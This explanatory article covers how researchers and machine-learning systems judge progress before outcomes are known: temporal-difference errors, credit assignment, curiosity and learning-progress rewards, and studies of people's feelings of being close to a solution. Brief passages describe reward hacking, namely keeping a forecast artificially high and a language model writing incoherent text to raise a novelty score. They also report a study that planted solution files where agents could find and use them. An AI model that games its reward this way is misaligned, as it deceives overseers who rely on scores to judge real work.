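# How researchers judge their own progress, and what does that job in machines

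## What is a self-generated progress signal, and why would a researcher need one?

Researchers usually find out whether a project has worked only when it is over, which can take months or years. Until then they have to keep deciding whether to carry on, change course or stop. They base these decisions partly on their experiments and partly on their own reactions, such as interest in a result, boredom, surprise, a feeling of being close, or a hunch that a direction is promising. A self-generated progress signal is an indication of this second kind, produced by the person or machine doing the work before anyone knows the outcome.

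A cell biologist eight months into a project suspects that a certain protein makes wounds close faster, but she has no results yet and nobody can tell her whether she is right. She has to decide whether to continue. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) presents an economic model of this decision, in which researchers improve an idea over time while learning whether the scientific community will adopt it, and abandon the project as they grow more pessimistic about its chances. In that model, the decision depends on the researcher's current estimate of success, which she has to form herself from what she has seen.

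The question matters for AI because language models learn difficult tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. If the task is a maths problem, a computer can check the answer, so the model can make a great many attempts and get a grade on each. By contrast, a scientist who brings two projects a year to a clear verdict will get about eighty verdicts in a forty-year career, and many people become good researchers long before the eightieth. Much of their skill must come from something else, perhaps mentors and papers, innate ability, or their own running sense of how the work is going. A machine that had to learn research from few graded outcomes would need a substitute for whichever of these matters most.

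Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, leans towards the running sense. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because the learner already has a feel for how badly the driving is going, and he linked that feel to the emotions. He regards human learning as "a proof that it can be done" by machines. He also conceded that people can do the same things without such a sense, only more slowly. Being slower matters far more to someone who gets eighty attempts in a lifetime than to someone whose attempts take little time or money.

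### One project in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *policy* is the rule, or the trained model, that chooses the next action. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The state is everything that bears on what happens next, which for the biologist means her data, her equipment and what she knows. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from start to graded end, such as a language model's full answer to a maths problem or the biologist's whole project. It is written as the sequence s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂ and so on until the attempt ends, where each r is the reward that follows an action. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls the same sequence a trajectory or an episode.

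An *outcome reward* is a score given only when the work is finished. In the biologist's case, R is 1 if another laboratory replicates her result and 0 if not, and every earlier reward is 0.

A *value function* is an estimate of the reward still to be expected from the present state under the current policy:

V(s) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … | sₜ = s ]

The E stands for an average over all the ways the project could go from here. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less; with γ = 1, as in everything below, they count in full. The formula defines the true average, which a learner can only estimate. Because the biologist can receive just one reward, of 0 or 1, her V is her probability of success. V depends on the current policy, so the same half-finished project has a higher V for someone who would recheck the analysis code than for someone who would not.

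A *prediction error* is the change in that estimate, plus any reward received, from one step to the next. Textbooks also call it the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the biologist initially puts her chance of success at 0.20. She runs a pilot in which she scratches a gap into a layer of cells, adds the protein, and films the gap closing faster than it does in untreated cells. Her estimate rises to 0.50. Then she runs a control with an inert protein, and the gap closes faster there too. Any added protein might have this effect, so she lowers her estimate to 0.15. Two weeks later she finds that the script that reads the films had swapped the labels on some of the plates. With the labels corrected, the control looks as it should, but the same script had read the pilot films, so she raises her estimate only to 0.45. Finally, another laboratory repeats the experiment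 and gets the same result.

| Event | Estimate before | Estimate after | Prediction error | Credit from outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot works | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.80 |
| Control fails | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.35 | +0.80 |
| She finds the bug | 0.15 | 0.45 | +0.30 | +0.80 |
| Replication succeeds | 0.45 | 1.0 (the reward itself) | +0.55 | +0.80 |

Once the project ends there is no reward left to expect, so the value of the final state is 0 and the last error is 1 + 0 − 0.45 = +0.55. The four errors add up to 0.80, which is the outcome minus her first estimate. They have to, because each estimate in the middle enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

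(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (R − V₃) = R − V₀

If the replication had failed, the last error would have been −0.45 and the errors would have added up to −0.20, which is again the outcome minus the first estimate. This equality is exact as long as she judges situations by the same standard throughout, but only approximate if she changes her mind halfway about how much a good pilot is worth.

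Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use an everyday example in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. A driver leaving the office expects to be home in 30 minutes. Rain raises the estimate to 40, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it to 40 again, and the drive ends up taking 43. The errors of +10, −5, +5 and +3 add up to the 13 minutes by which the first estimate was short. On another day, the driver is stuck in a jam 25 minutes after leaving and expects the rest of the trip to take 25 more. The driver can conclude that 30 was too optimistic before getting home. Sutton had explained in 1988 that conventional methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome, whereas temporal-difference methods learn from the difference between successive predictions. In the week the control fails, the biologist can likewise revise her opinion of projects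 that start like this one, without waiting for the replication.

### What the final score leaves out

The last column of the table comes from a different way of learning. *Credit assignment* means working out which steps of a long attempt caused its success or failure. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. When feedback comes late and contains little information about causes, it is hard to tell a lucky result from one produced by good decisions. For example, a successful replication does not show the biologist whether her debugging helped or whether the replication would have worked without it.

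The simplest solution is to give every step the same credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes a method of this kind called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and the credit for attempt i is its own reward minus the group's average:

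Âᵢ = R(τᵢ) − (1/G) Σⱼ R(τⱼ)

Here τᵢ is the i-th rollout, and every token (a word or part of a word) in it gets the same Âᵢ. Suppose five biologists with the same policy work on the same question and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.20, so each step of the successful project gets 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, including writing the script that swapped the labels. Each step of the four failed projects gets −0.20, even where the controls were careful.

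This crude method works when there are many attempts, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and averaging over enough attempts reveals the difference. It works less well as tasks get longer. Zhang estimates that a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, and that tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns take 100,000 to 500,000 or more. By Zhang's rough estimate, in a task with a hundred turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal about any one action is about a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI systems that carry out long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*. They found that in both training and evaluation, a single final score becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and developers respond by creating step-by-step signals. A research project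 is very long and allows very few attempts, which is about the worst case for averaging.

Prediction errors give some steps more credit than others, and Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) based a training method on this in *RUDDER*. A model learns to predict the final score from the attempt so far, and each step receives the change in the prediction as its reward. They proved that spreading the reward along the attempt leaves the best policy unchanged, and on artificial tasks with delayed rewards their method learned exponentially faster than several standard methods. Its use in research is limited because the predictor trains only on completed attempts. They also proved that the number of updates ordinary temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the delay. A good forecast can therefore spare a learner from waiting for each outcome,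 but in these methods the forecast comes from a large stock of earlier outcomes.

### Reward, forecast and news

People easily confuse reward, value and prediction error, since "the project is going well" could refer to any of them. The reward is what the biologist wants, a result that replicates. The value is her forecast of how likely she is to get it, and the prediction error is the amount by which that forecast has just changed. If her forecast rises from 0.15 to 0.45 in the week she finds her bug, while a colleague's falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the colleague has had the worse week but still has the better project. Whether to continue depends on the current forecast and on what else one could do with the time, so a bad week alone is not a reason to quit a project that still stands at 0.80. The prediction error matters for learning, because it shows that an earlier forecast was off.

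Using the forecast itself as the reward when training a model causes a different problem. If a project with a forecast of 0.50 earns 0.50 every month, the best strategy is to keep it promising forever. This is *reward hacking*, raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Rewarding changes in the forecast removes that incentive, because a project whose forecast stays the same earns nothing. It also cancels out exaggeration. If someone talks a project up from 0.20 to 0.90, they gain 0.70, but when the replication fails, the forecast drops to 0 and they lose 0.90. Their total is −0.20, the same as for an honest forecaster whose project started at 0.20 and failed.

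But the correction depends on the project reaching its end. If the biologist had quit at 0.15, she would never have found out whether 0.15 was right. If she had then recorded the project as a failure, her records would have seemed to confirm that she was right to react so strongly to a failed control.

A single piece of news also doesn't show whether the action that produced it was a good choice. The control lowered her forecast by 0.35, and a learner who judged each action by the one error that followed it would soon stop running controls. Averaging the errors fixes this. Suppose she had expected the control to pass seven times in ten, and a pass would have raised her forecast by 0.15, to 0.65. The average error from running it was then 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0. When a forecast is accurate, the errors from following one's usual policy average zero, and an action deserves credit to the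 extent that its own errors average above zero. Reinforcement learning researchers call this surplus the action's advantage.

Even the average does not show where the fault was. It was in a script she had written months before, and the error showed up only when she ran the control. Zhang strictly distinguishes forecasting from causing, and treats a score from a learned forecast as a proxy until someone checks it, for instance by going back to the same point and trying something else. Zhang also constructs a case in which two worlds leave identical records of history, action and reward, although the action helps in one world and hurts in the other, so the records alone cannot show whether the action helped or hurt.

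### Whose signal is it?

The failed control and the drop to 0.15 happened on the same afternoon but came from different sources. An *intermediate signal* is any indication, before the outcome is known, of whether the work is going well. The film of the closing gap was an intermediate signal from the experiment. The drop to 0.15 was a self-generated one, because it came from the biologist's own judgment. A colleague who watched the same film and distrusted the script might have stayed at 0.40. Similarly, when a model writes software, a failing test comes from the environment, while an estimate that the whole design is a dead end comes from the model. Most useful self-generated signals draw on experimental ones, but the two go wrong in different ways, since contamination can ruin a control and a researcher can make a bad forecast even from perfect data.

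Some self-generated signals, such as curiosity, indicate that something is worth learning whether or not it helps the project, so they don't forecast success. When an agent computes its own reward on such grounds, researchers call it an *intrinsic reward*. One version is based on *learning progress*, the rate at which the agent's mistakes on an activity are falling.

| What a researcher notices | What it might indicate | Nearest machine candidate |
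|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, surprise | There is something to learn here | Intrinsic reward for novelty, failed predictions or learning progress |
| A sense of being close | The answer is near | A critic (a learned value function used while training a policy), or internal representations of success (patterns inside a model that track how well it is doing) |
| A sense of promise | This direction will pay off | A critic's estimate early in the attempt |
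| Moods that rise and fall with progress | Work is going better or worse than expected | Prediction errors |
| Doubt about one step | This step is unsound | A process reward model, which scores each step of an attempt |
| Second thoughts about a draft | The work needs revising | Self-critique, in which a model assesses its own output |

The pairings are based on the job each signal would do, which doesn't imply that the paired signals share a mechanism. The process reward model fits least well because it is usually a separate grader. Its scores are intermediate signals, but they become self-generated only if the model doing the work learns to produce them itself.

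## Can curiosity and surprise guide research when no reward is in sight?

Before the biologist could estimate her project's chances, she had to become interested in the protein. People choose much of what they look at out of curiosity, long before they can forecast an outcome, so curiosity is an obvious candidate for guiding research while rewards are far away. Psychologists and computer scientists have two main explanations of what triggers it.

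### A gap in knowledge, and how fast it closes

In 1994 the behavioural economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. This *information gap* account explains why a little knowledge can make someone more curious. The biologist who suspects that the protein closes wounds faster wants to know why, but someone who has never heard of the protein has no gap to notice. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, add that further information gradually satisfies curiosity, so it is strongest at intermediate levels of knowledge. Consistent with this, Liquin (2026) reports in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* that people in experiments with trivia questions tend to be most curious when they are moderately confident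 that they already know the answer.

Some gaps in knowledge never close, however hard people work on them. The learning-progress hypothesis deals with this by tying curiosity to how fast a person's predictions are improving. The idea began as a way to build machines. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for observations that its model of the world had predicted badly. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, explains that such a program can get stuck on noise, where its errors never fall, and that a later version rewarded the fall in errors instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan used the idea in robotics, and Oudeyer and the neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb later applied it to human curiosity.

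In its simplest form, *learning progress* on an activity is

LP = E(before) − E(now)

where E is the share of wrong guesses over a run of recent attempts. These are mistakes about what will happen in the world. They differ from the prediction errors in the biologist's forecasts, which were changes in expected reward.

Suppose the biologist spends part of each week guessing results before she looks at them. She guesses whether a drug she has used for years will slow her cells, whether a new stain will work on a given sample, and which of two identically treated dishes will close its gap first, which is purely a matter of chance.

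| Activity | Errors last week | Errors this week | Reward for error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 5% | 5% | 5 | 0 |
| New stain | 40% | 25% | 25 | 15 |
| Identical dishes | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its current error rate chooses the identical dishes and stays with them, because practice can't bring its error below 50%. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching static because it can never predict the next image. An agent rewarded for learning progress chooses the new stain. Once its errors there level off, the reward drops to 0 and it moves on.

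The simple formula goes wrong when something familiar changes. If the supplier alters the old drug and her errors jump from 5% to 30%, learning progress is −25, and the drug falls to the bottom of the list just when there is something to learn about it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) raised this objection to a review by the psychologist Francesco Poli and colleagues in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*. They recommended |E(before) − E(now)|, which gives 25 and moves the drug to the top. They cited an experiment in which the share of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task. They also pointed out that there is no standard formula. Different researchers have measured falling errors or changes in the percentage of correct answers, in competence, or in the precision of an internal model.

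The absolute value makes luck look like progress when data are scarce. If the biologist makes only 20 guesses a week about the identical dishes, luck alone typically changes her error rate by about 16 points from one week to the next. These changes average out to zero with the signed formula, but with the absolute value they average about 13 points, close to the real 15-point progress on the stain. At 200 guesses a week the false progress shrinks to about 4 points, but few research questions allow 200 quick guesses.

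### Do people follow their own progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis on 382 adults with an online game. On each trial, a participant chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and got immediate feedback. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. In the next, one feature still determined the answer, but another varied without mattering. The hardest learnable family required combining two features. In the random family, the game drew a new preference every time, so neither a rule nor memorising could help. Participants played each family 15 times, then chose freely among them for 250 trials. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test.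 The other 186 were given no goal.

Participants who expected a test spent 37% of their free choices on the random family, compared with 23% for those without a goal. More of them also mastered all three learnable families (88 of 196, against 52 of 186). The instruction to learn led people to choose harder material, but it also led some of them to keep working on a task that could not be learned.

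To find out what drove the choices, Ten and colleagues assumed that each family had a certain appeal at each moment:

appeal = w₁ × (share correct) + w₂ × (learning progress)

The share correct covered the last 15 tries at that family, and learning progress was the change in that share between the earlier and later of those tries. The weights w₁ and w₂ varied from person to person. For 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the rest, this formula described the choices better than a formula with only one of the two terms. People who mainly followed the share correct, and preferred families where they did badly, drifted towards the random family. People who mainly followed learning progress drifted there much less, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, against 35% of the others. This doesn't show that following progress caused the better learning, because the researchers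 inferred the weights from the same choices that led to that learning.

An earlier study had asked adults to report their progress on 64 games and found no connection between those reports and the games they chose next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, therefore calculated progress from people's behavior. Their 55 participants played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters, guessing where behind a long hedge each one would reappear. They received no reward for a good guess and could switch characters at any time. One character's hiding places varied widely around a fairly stable spot, another's were clustered closely around a spot that often moved, and the third's were in between. Progress on a trial was the previous trial's error minus the current trial's error.

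People tended to stay with a character while they were improving. Each standard deviation of extra progress reduced their tendency to switch by about 12%. When they switched, each standard deviation of novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The attraction of novelty faded as the game went on.

The evidence from children is weaker. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, gave a touchscreen version of the game to 102 children of about four and analysed data from 87. The children preferred newer characters and characters for which a model of their learning predicted more progress, while the size of the errors they could expect had no detectable effect. But the effect of predicted progress may be very small, since the plausible range for its multiplier on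 the odds was 1.02 to 1.99, and 1 would mean no effect. As a group, the children also didn't get better at guessing. Those who improved were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress, but those who did worse tended to leave when their progress was high, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

So people seem to notice whether they are improving, and they use this alongside novelty and difficulty. Ten and colleagues suggest that progress might matter more in science, where many questions are too hard or have no answer. That is plausible but untested. People got feedback on every guess within seconds in these games, whereas the biologist might get only a few informative results in a month, too few to tell improvement from luck.

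### What scientists do with a surprise

Surprise is common in laboratories. Starting in the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied four biochemistry laboratories at Stanford, recording their meetings and interviewing the researchers. More than half of their experiments gave unexpected results, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure*. Foresight Institute's *learning from science* reports that the share was above 75% in some laboratories, even though the researchers mostly used established techniques.

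The scientists almost always blamed a mistake first, even when the same anomaly came back several times. Sometimes a researcher worked for a month and then threw all the data away because they made no sense. Dunbar also told Times Higher Education that laboratories have fairly sophisticated ways of dealing with unexpected findings. One is to compare the result with a similar one to work out what went wrong. According to *Kevin Dunbar*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2010, laboratories that were not progressing tended to compare results only within their own narrow area, for example explaining one result in the bacterium E. coli by another result in E. coli.

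If more than half of all results are surprising, researchers can't use surprise alone to decide which to pursue. They are often right to blame the method first, and the biologist's failed control did come from a faulty script, but they can go on blaming it for too long. Suppose that one anomaly in ten is a real effect, and that a real effect shows up again in nine repeats out of ten, but an error in only two. After a single sighting, the chance that the effect is real is 10%. If it comes back once, the chance rises to 33%, and if it comes back twice, to 69%. But this works only if a repeat would avoid the original error. If the biologist had repeated her control and read the films with the same script, the same wrong result could have come back every time.

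Learning progress can also be a misleading guide. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two astronomers at Bell Labs, found static in their radio telescope that they couldn't get rid of. It turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe, and they won the 1978 Nobel Prize in physics for the discovery. Until they had an explanation, they were making no progress on the static, so if they had chosen their work by recent progress, they would have switched to something else.

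### Curiosity as a reward for machines

Before 2025, most work on machine curiosity used simulated environments such as video games, where rewards can be too rare to learn from. The basic method is a *prediction-error bonus*, and it works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. A separate network, the world model, has predicted what the agent will see next.
3. The agent receives a bonus equal to the size of the mistake, on top of any reward from the game.
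4. The world model trains on what actually happened, so the same event earns a smaller bonus next time.

*Random network distillation* replaces the world model with a simpler test of familiarity. One network, with random weights that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers for every image the agent meets, and its error is the bonus. The error is low for images like those it has trained on and high for new ones, so the bonus is higher for places the agent has not been. This avoids predicting an unpredictable future, but a screen that never repeats an image can still look new for a long time.

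A *learning-progress reward* compares the world model before and after it has learned from an observation:

r = log p(after) − log p(before)

Here p is the probability the model gives to what actually happened. If learning raises p from 0.25 to 0.50, the reward is 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms. For the identical dishes, p is 0.50 before and after learning, so the reward is 0, whereas a prediction-error bonus of −log p would be 1 bit every time.

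In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) proved that, in general, average surprise (the average value of −log p) is the sum of the information the agent gains about how its environment works and the randomness that would remain even if it knew everything. An agent can therefore maximise surprise by seeking out randomness. They trained agents on several such rewards in three environments, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In ordinary Mastermind, where nothing is random, the surprise reward worked almost perfectly. They then added a colour that scrambled part of the feedback whenever the agent used it. The agent trained on surprise did worse than one that guessed at random, while agents trained on learning progress still did well.

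The learning-progress reward used to take a lot of computation because the world model had to be retrained during every attempt. Elmoznino and colleagues avoided this with a sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, which improves its predictions just by reading more observations. They proved that the method approximates information gain when each result depends only on the hidden facts and the experiment the agent chooses. This condition holds for a series of separate assays, but not for a project in which each step changes the starting point of the next. For such projects, they proved that no reward computed from a limited number of the model's predictions equals the information gain in every environment.

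In one experiment with a language model, rewarding surprise, measured as prediction error, worked better than rewarding learning progress. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used a text game in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed animals. One copy of a small language model predicted what would happen next, another wrote plain-language hypotheses to improve those predictions, and a separate agent gathered evidence. On a scale where 0 means the hypotheses didn't help and 1 is perfect, predictions about growing plants scored 0.62 when the agent was rewarded for prediction error, 0.34 when it acted at random, and −0.07 when it was rewarded for absolute learning progress.

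This game suited surprise unusually well because it had no source of noise, and its more complicated events had longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. The events with the biggest errors were therefore the ones most worth studying. The shortage of data described above made the learning-progress agent's estimates of progress on single events very noisy, and the agent spent most of its time on trivial movements. When the researchers sorted events into types by hand and measured progress for each type, the agent's score rose to 0.42. The choice between the two bonuses depends on how much noise there is and how many attempts the agent can make, and real research usually involves plenty of noise and allows few attempts.

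### Is a language model that tries many things curious?

To apply these bonuses to a language model that writes out its reasoning, researchers must decide what should count as new. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a method that rewards reasoning steps the model gave a low probability, which is meant to keep its attempts varied because they tend to become more alike during training. A penalty stops a few extremely unlikely words from earning most of the bonus. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that with simple versions of such rewards, a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. This is reward hacking, and also a form of the noisy-TV problem in which the model produces the noise itself.

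Amayuelas and colleagues see a more basic problem with rewarding unusual wording. The reward measures the model's own output, so it can rise while the model learns nothing about the world. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions for what they will teach it, and keeps what it has learned afterwards. For example, such an agent studying a new material would work out what each of its hypotheses predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, rather than testing them in any order.

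Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model updates its predictions when it reads the results of its own experiments. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text no longer fits in its memory. This distinction matters most where nobody can score the result. They acknowledge that AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, which generate and test large numbers of programs, have made great progress on mathematical problems. Those systems could do without curiosity because people had supplied a way to score each candidate.

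The closest example of curiosity in machine research is AutoDiscovery. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after each experiment on a real dataset, and the change in its estimate is the reward that directs the search. The system chooses its own questions, although people still supply the data. The method depends on the model's estimates being reasonable, because ordinary results will count as surprising if the model is confidently wrong.

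Even when agents come across something important, they often don't follow it up. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where agents would run into them. In one set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution file in about 80% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 98% of attempts at a set of everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

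An agent might leave a solution file alone because using it looks like cheating, but that doesn't easily explain why agents became less likely to use the solutions they found when researchers gave them an extra editing tool for software tasks. On the command-line tasks, more time to reason raised gpt-oss-120b's rate of use from 11% to 37%. The prompt that most increased the agents' use of solutions there also gave the best results on the original tasks, where there was no solution to find. These were 2025 models, well behind the best ones of late 2026, so current rates may be quite different. The scientists Dunbar studied noticed their anomalies and explained them away, whereas these agents often didn't react at all.

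### Interest in a question and the chance of answering it

Curiosity can help a researcher choose what to look at and, if it follows learning progress, when to stop looking, but it doesn't predict whether a project will succeed. Before her control experiment, the biologist thought it had a 70% chance of passing. A pass would have carried 0.5 bits of surprise, while the failure carried 1.7. A surprise bonus would therefore have been over three times as large for the failure, which cut her estimate of success from 0.50 to 0.15. Before the replication, she put the chance of success at 0.45. Success carried 1.2 bits and failure would have carried 0.9, so the bonus was only slightly larger for the result she had worked for than for the one she feared.

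Learning progress has the same limitation. Someone who spends a year on a treatment that doesn't work may make steady learning progress throughout, by getting better at predicting how it will fail. That knowledge may be worth having, but it isn't a sign that the treatment is about to work. A feeling of being close, by contrast, is a prediction about the outcome, which can turn out true or false.

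Curiosity also doesn't seem to depend on how hard it is to find out the answer. Liquin ran three experiments with 419 people, who rated their curiosity about trivia questions after learning how hard it would be to see the answer. In one experiment, seeing it took either 15 or 60 key presses. Average curiosity on a seven-point scale was 3.53 for the easy answers and 3.56 for the hard ones. In another experiment, people saw the answer only if they solved a word puzzle within nine seconds. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they tried and 42% of the hard ones, yet in the group that had to try every puzzle, average curiosity was 4.18 when the puzzle was easy and 4.17 when it was hard.

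People's choices differed from how they felt. When they could skip the puzzles, they tried about nine out of ten easy ones and eight out of ten hard ones. Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity depends on how much one would learn from the answer, regardless of the chance of getting it. Trivia questions are far from research, and the effort in these experiments had nothing to do with the questions. Liquin expects that effort might reduce curiosity when it signals that learning will be slow. But if the pattern carries over, the biologist could be equally curious about a question she could probably settle in a week and one that would take two years and probably fail. To choose between them, she would also need to estimate how much time and effort each would take and how likely it was to yield an answer.

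## How accurate is a researcher's sense of closeness and promise?

Before the biologist has any data, she can judge a project's chances only by her sense of which idea is promising. Scientists have often described this sense, and some have trusted it a great deal.

The best-known account comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in a 1908 lecture on mathematical invention. He thought that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that a feeling for elegance lets only the harmonious ones into consciousness. One of his discoveries came to him as he stepped onto a bus. He felt certain of it at once and checked it only after he got home. Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, developed the idea in a 1945 book, arguing that invention is largely choosing among combinations, guided by a sense of beauty. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi believed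 that scientists can sense they are getting nearer to a discovery before they know what it is.

Ilya Sutskever described something similar in the interview with Patel where he compared emotions to a value function. Asked about research taste, he said he looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain. For example, he thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter to intelligence but its neurons do, because there are so many of them. The more of these qualities an idea has, the more he trusts what he calls a top-down belief in it, which is "the thing that sustains you when the experiments contradict you". He needs this belief because a bug in the code can make an experiment fail even when the idea is right.

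The biologist had this problem when her control failed. Her conclusion depended partly on how confident she was beforehand. Her probability of success fell from 0.50 to 0.15, so her odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell from 1 to about 0.18. A colleague who gave the failed control the same weight but had started at 0.90 would have gone from odds of 9 to odds of 1.6, or a probability of 0.61. The biologist would be inclined to give up, while her colleague would look for a bug, and in this case there was one.

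Someone who had started at 0.99 would still be at 0.95 after the failed control, and it would take three independent failures of the same weight in all to bring them below one half. Such confidence helps only if ideas that feel 99% certain are nearly always right. Otherwise it leads people to spend years debugging a wrong idea. Sutskever's examples can't show how often such ideas are right, because he picked them knowing that they had worked. In Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, the psychologist Carola Salvi makes the same objection to the history of great discoveries, saying that people tend to report the insights that succeeded and neglect the ones that didn't.

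### Can people feel a solution coming?

In 1986 the psychologist Janet Metcalfe tested the sense of closeness by asking people to rate every ten seconds, on a 10-point scale, how close they felt to solving a puzzle. These are called *warmth ratings*, after the game in which players tell a searcher "warmer" or "colder". If people could feel the solution coming, their ratings should have climbed. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, report that on 78% of the puzzles people solved correctly, the ratings rose by no more than one point before the answer.

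*What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017) gives slightly different figures for the same experiment, with 76% of correct answers coming suddenly, compared with 52% of incorrect ones. A gradual climb was about twice as common before a wrong answer as before a right one.

Metcalfe and Wiebe tested whether this was true of all problems or only of insight problems, which depend on a single realisation. In one of their insight problems, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to work out when they covered half of it (day 59). The researchers gave 73 students five insight problems and five algebra problems, with up to four minutes for each. Every 15 seconds the students marked how close they felt on a line running from cold to hot. In the last minute before a correct answer, the marks moved gradually towards hot on the algebra problems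 but hardly moved on the insight problems.

The students had also ranked the problems of each kind beforehand, from the one they felt most likely to solve to the one they felt least likely to solve. Metcalfe and Wiebe scored the rankings with a measure called gamma:

G = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma is G = (C − D)/(C + D), calculated over every pair of problems in which the student solved one and missed the other. C is the number of pairs the student had ranked in the right order, and D is the number in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + G)/2, so the average gammas of 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight problems correspond to 70% and 54% of pairs.

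| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Problems they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Pairs in the right order, by the student's own feeling | 70% | 54% |
| Pairs in the right order, by how many students solved each problem | 80% | 89% |

On insight problems, the students' feelings predicted their own results barely better than chance, while the whole group's success rate predicted each student's results very well. If research is similar, the biologist could learn more about her chances from how comparable projects turned out than from her feelings about her own. Such comparisons are harder in research, because no two projects are as alike as two students' attempts at the same puzzle.

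A flat rating is also of little use for learning. Suppose a student solves a third of such problems, and her forecast stays at 0.34 until the answer appears. If she solves one, her prediction error is 0 at every step until the last, when it is +0.66. No earlier step gets credit, so she learns only what the outcome reward would have taught her. On algebra problems, where ratings climb, the steps that raised them could get credit.

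Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem, and they proposed defining one by its flat ratings of closeness. It would then be true by definition that people can't feel the solution to an insight problem coming. A researcher needs to know which kind of problem she is working on, but she can't tell from a flat rating while she is still stuck, because the rating is also flat when she is getting nowhere.

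### The same puzzles, solved in different ways

Algebra problems and riddles differ in many respects besides how suddenly people solve them, including difficulty and the number of steps. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) avoided these differences by using only magic tricks, which people can work out either suddenly or step by step. In the study, 51 students watched 15-second videos of 32 tricks, each up to three times. They rated how close they felt to a solution between showings and stopped when they thought they knew how the magician had done the trick. They then reported whether the answer had come as an "aha".

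This time the ratings did not distinguish the two kinds of solution. They barely rose before either kind, by an average of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale before insight solutions and 0.3 points before the others. The comparison needed at least three ratings per trick and could use only 212 of the 971 answers, so it might have missed a small difference.

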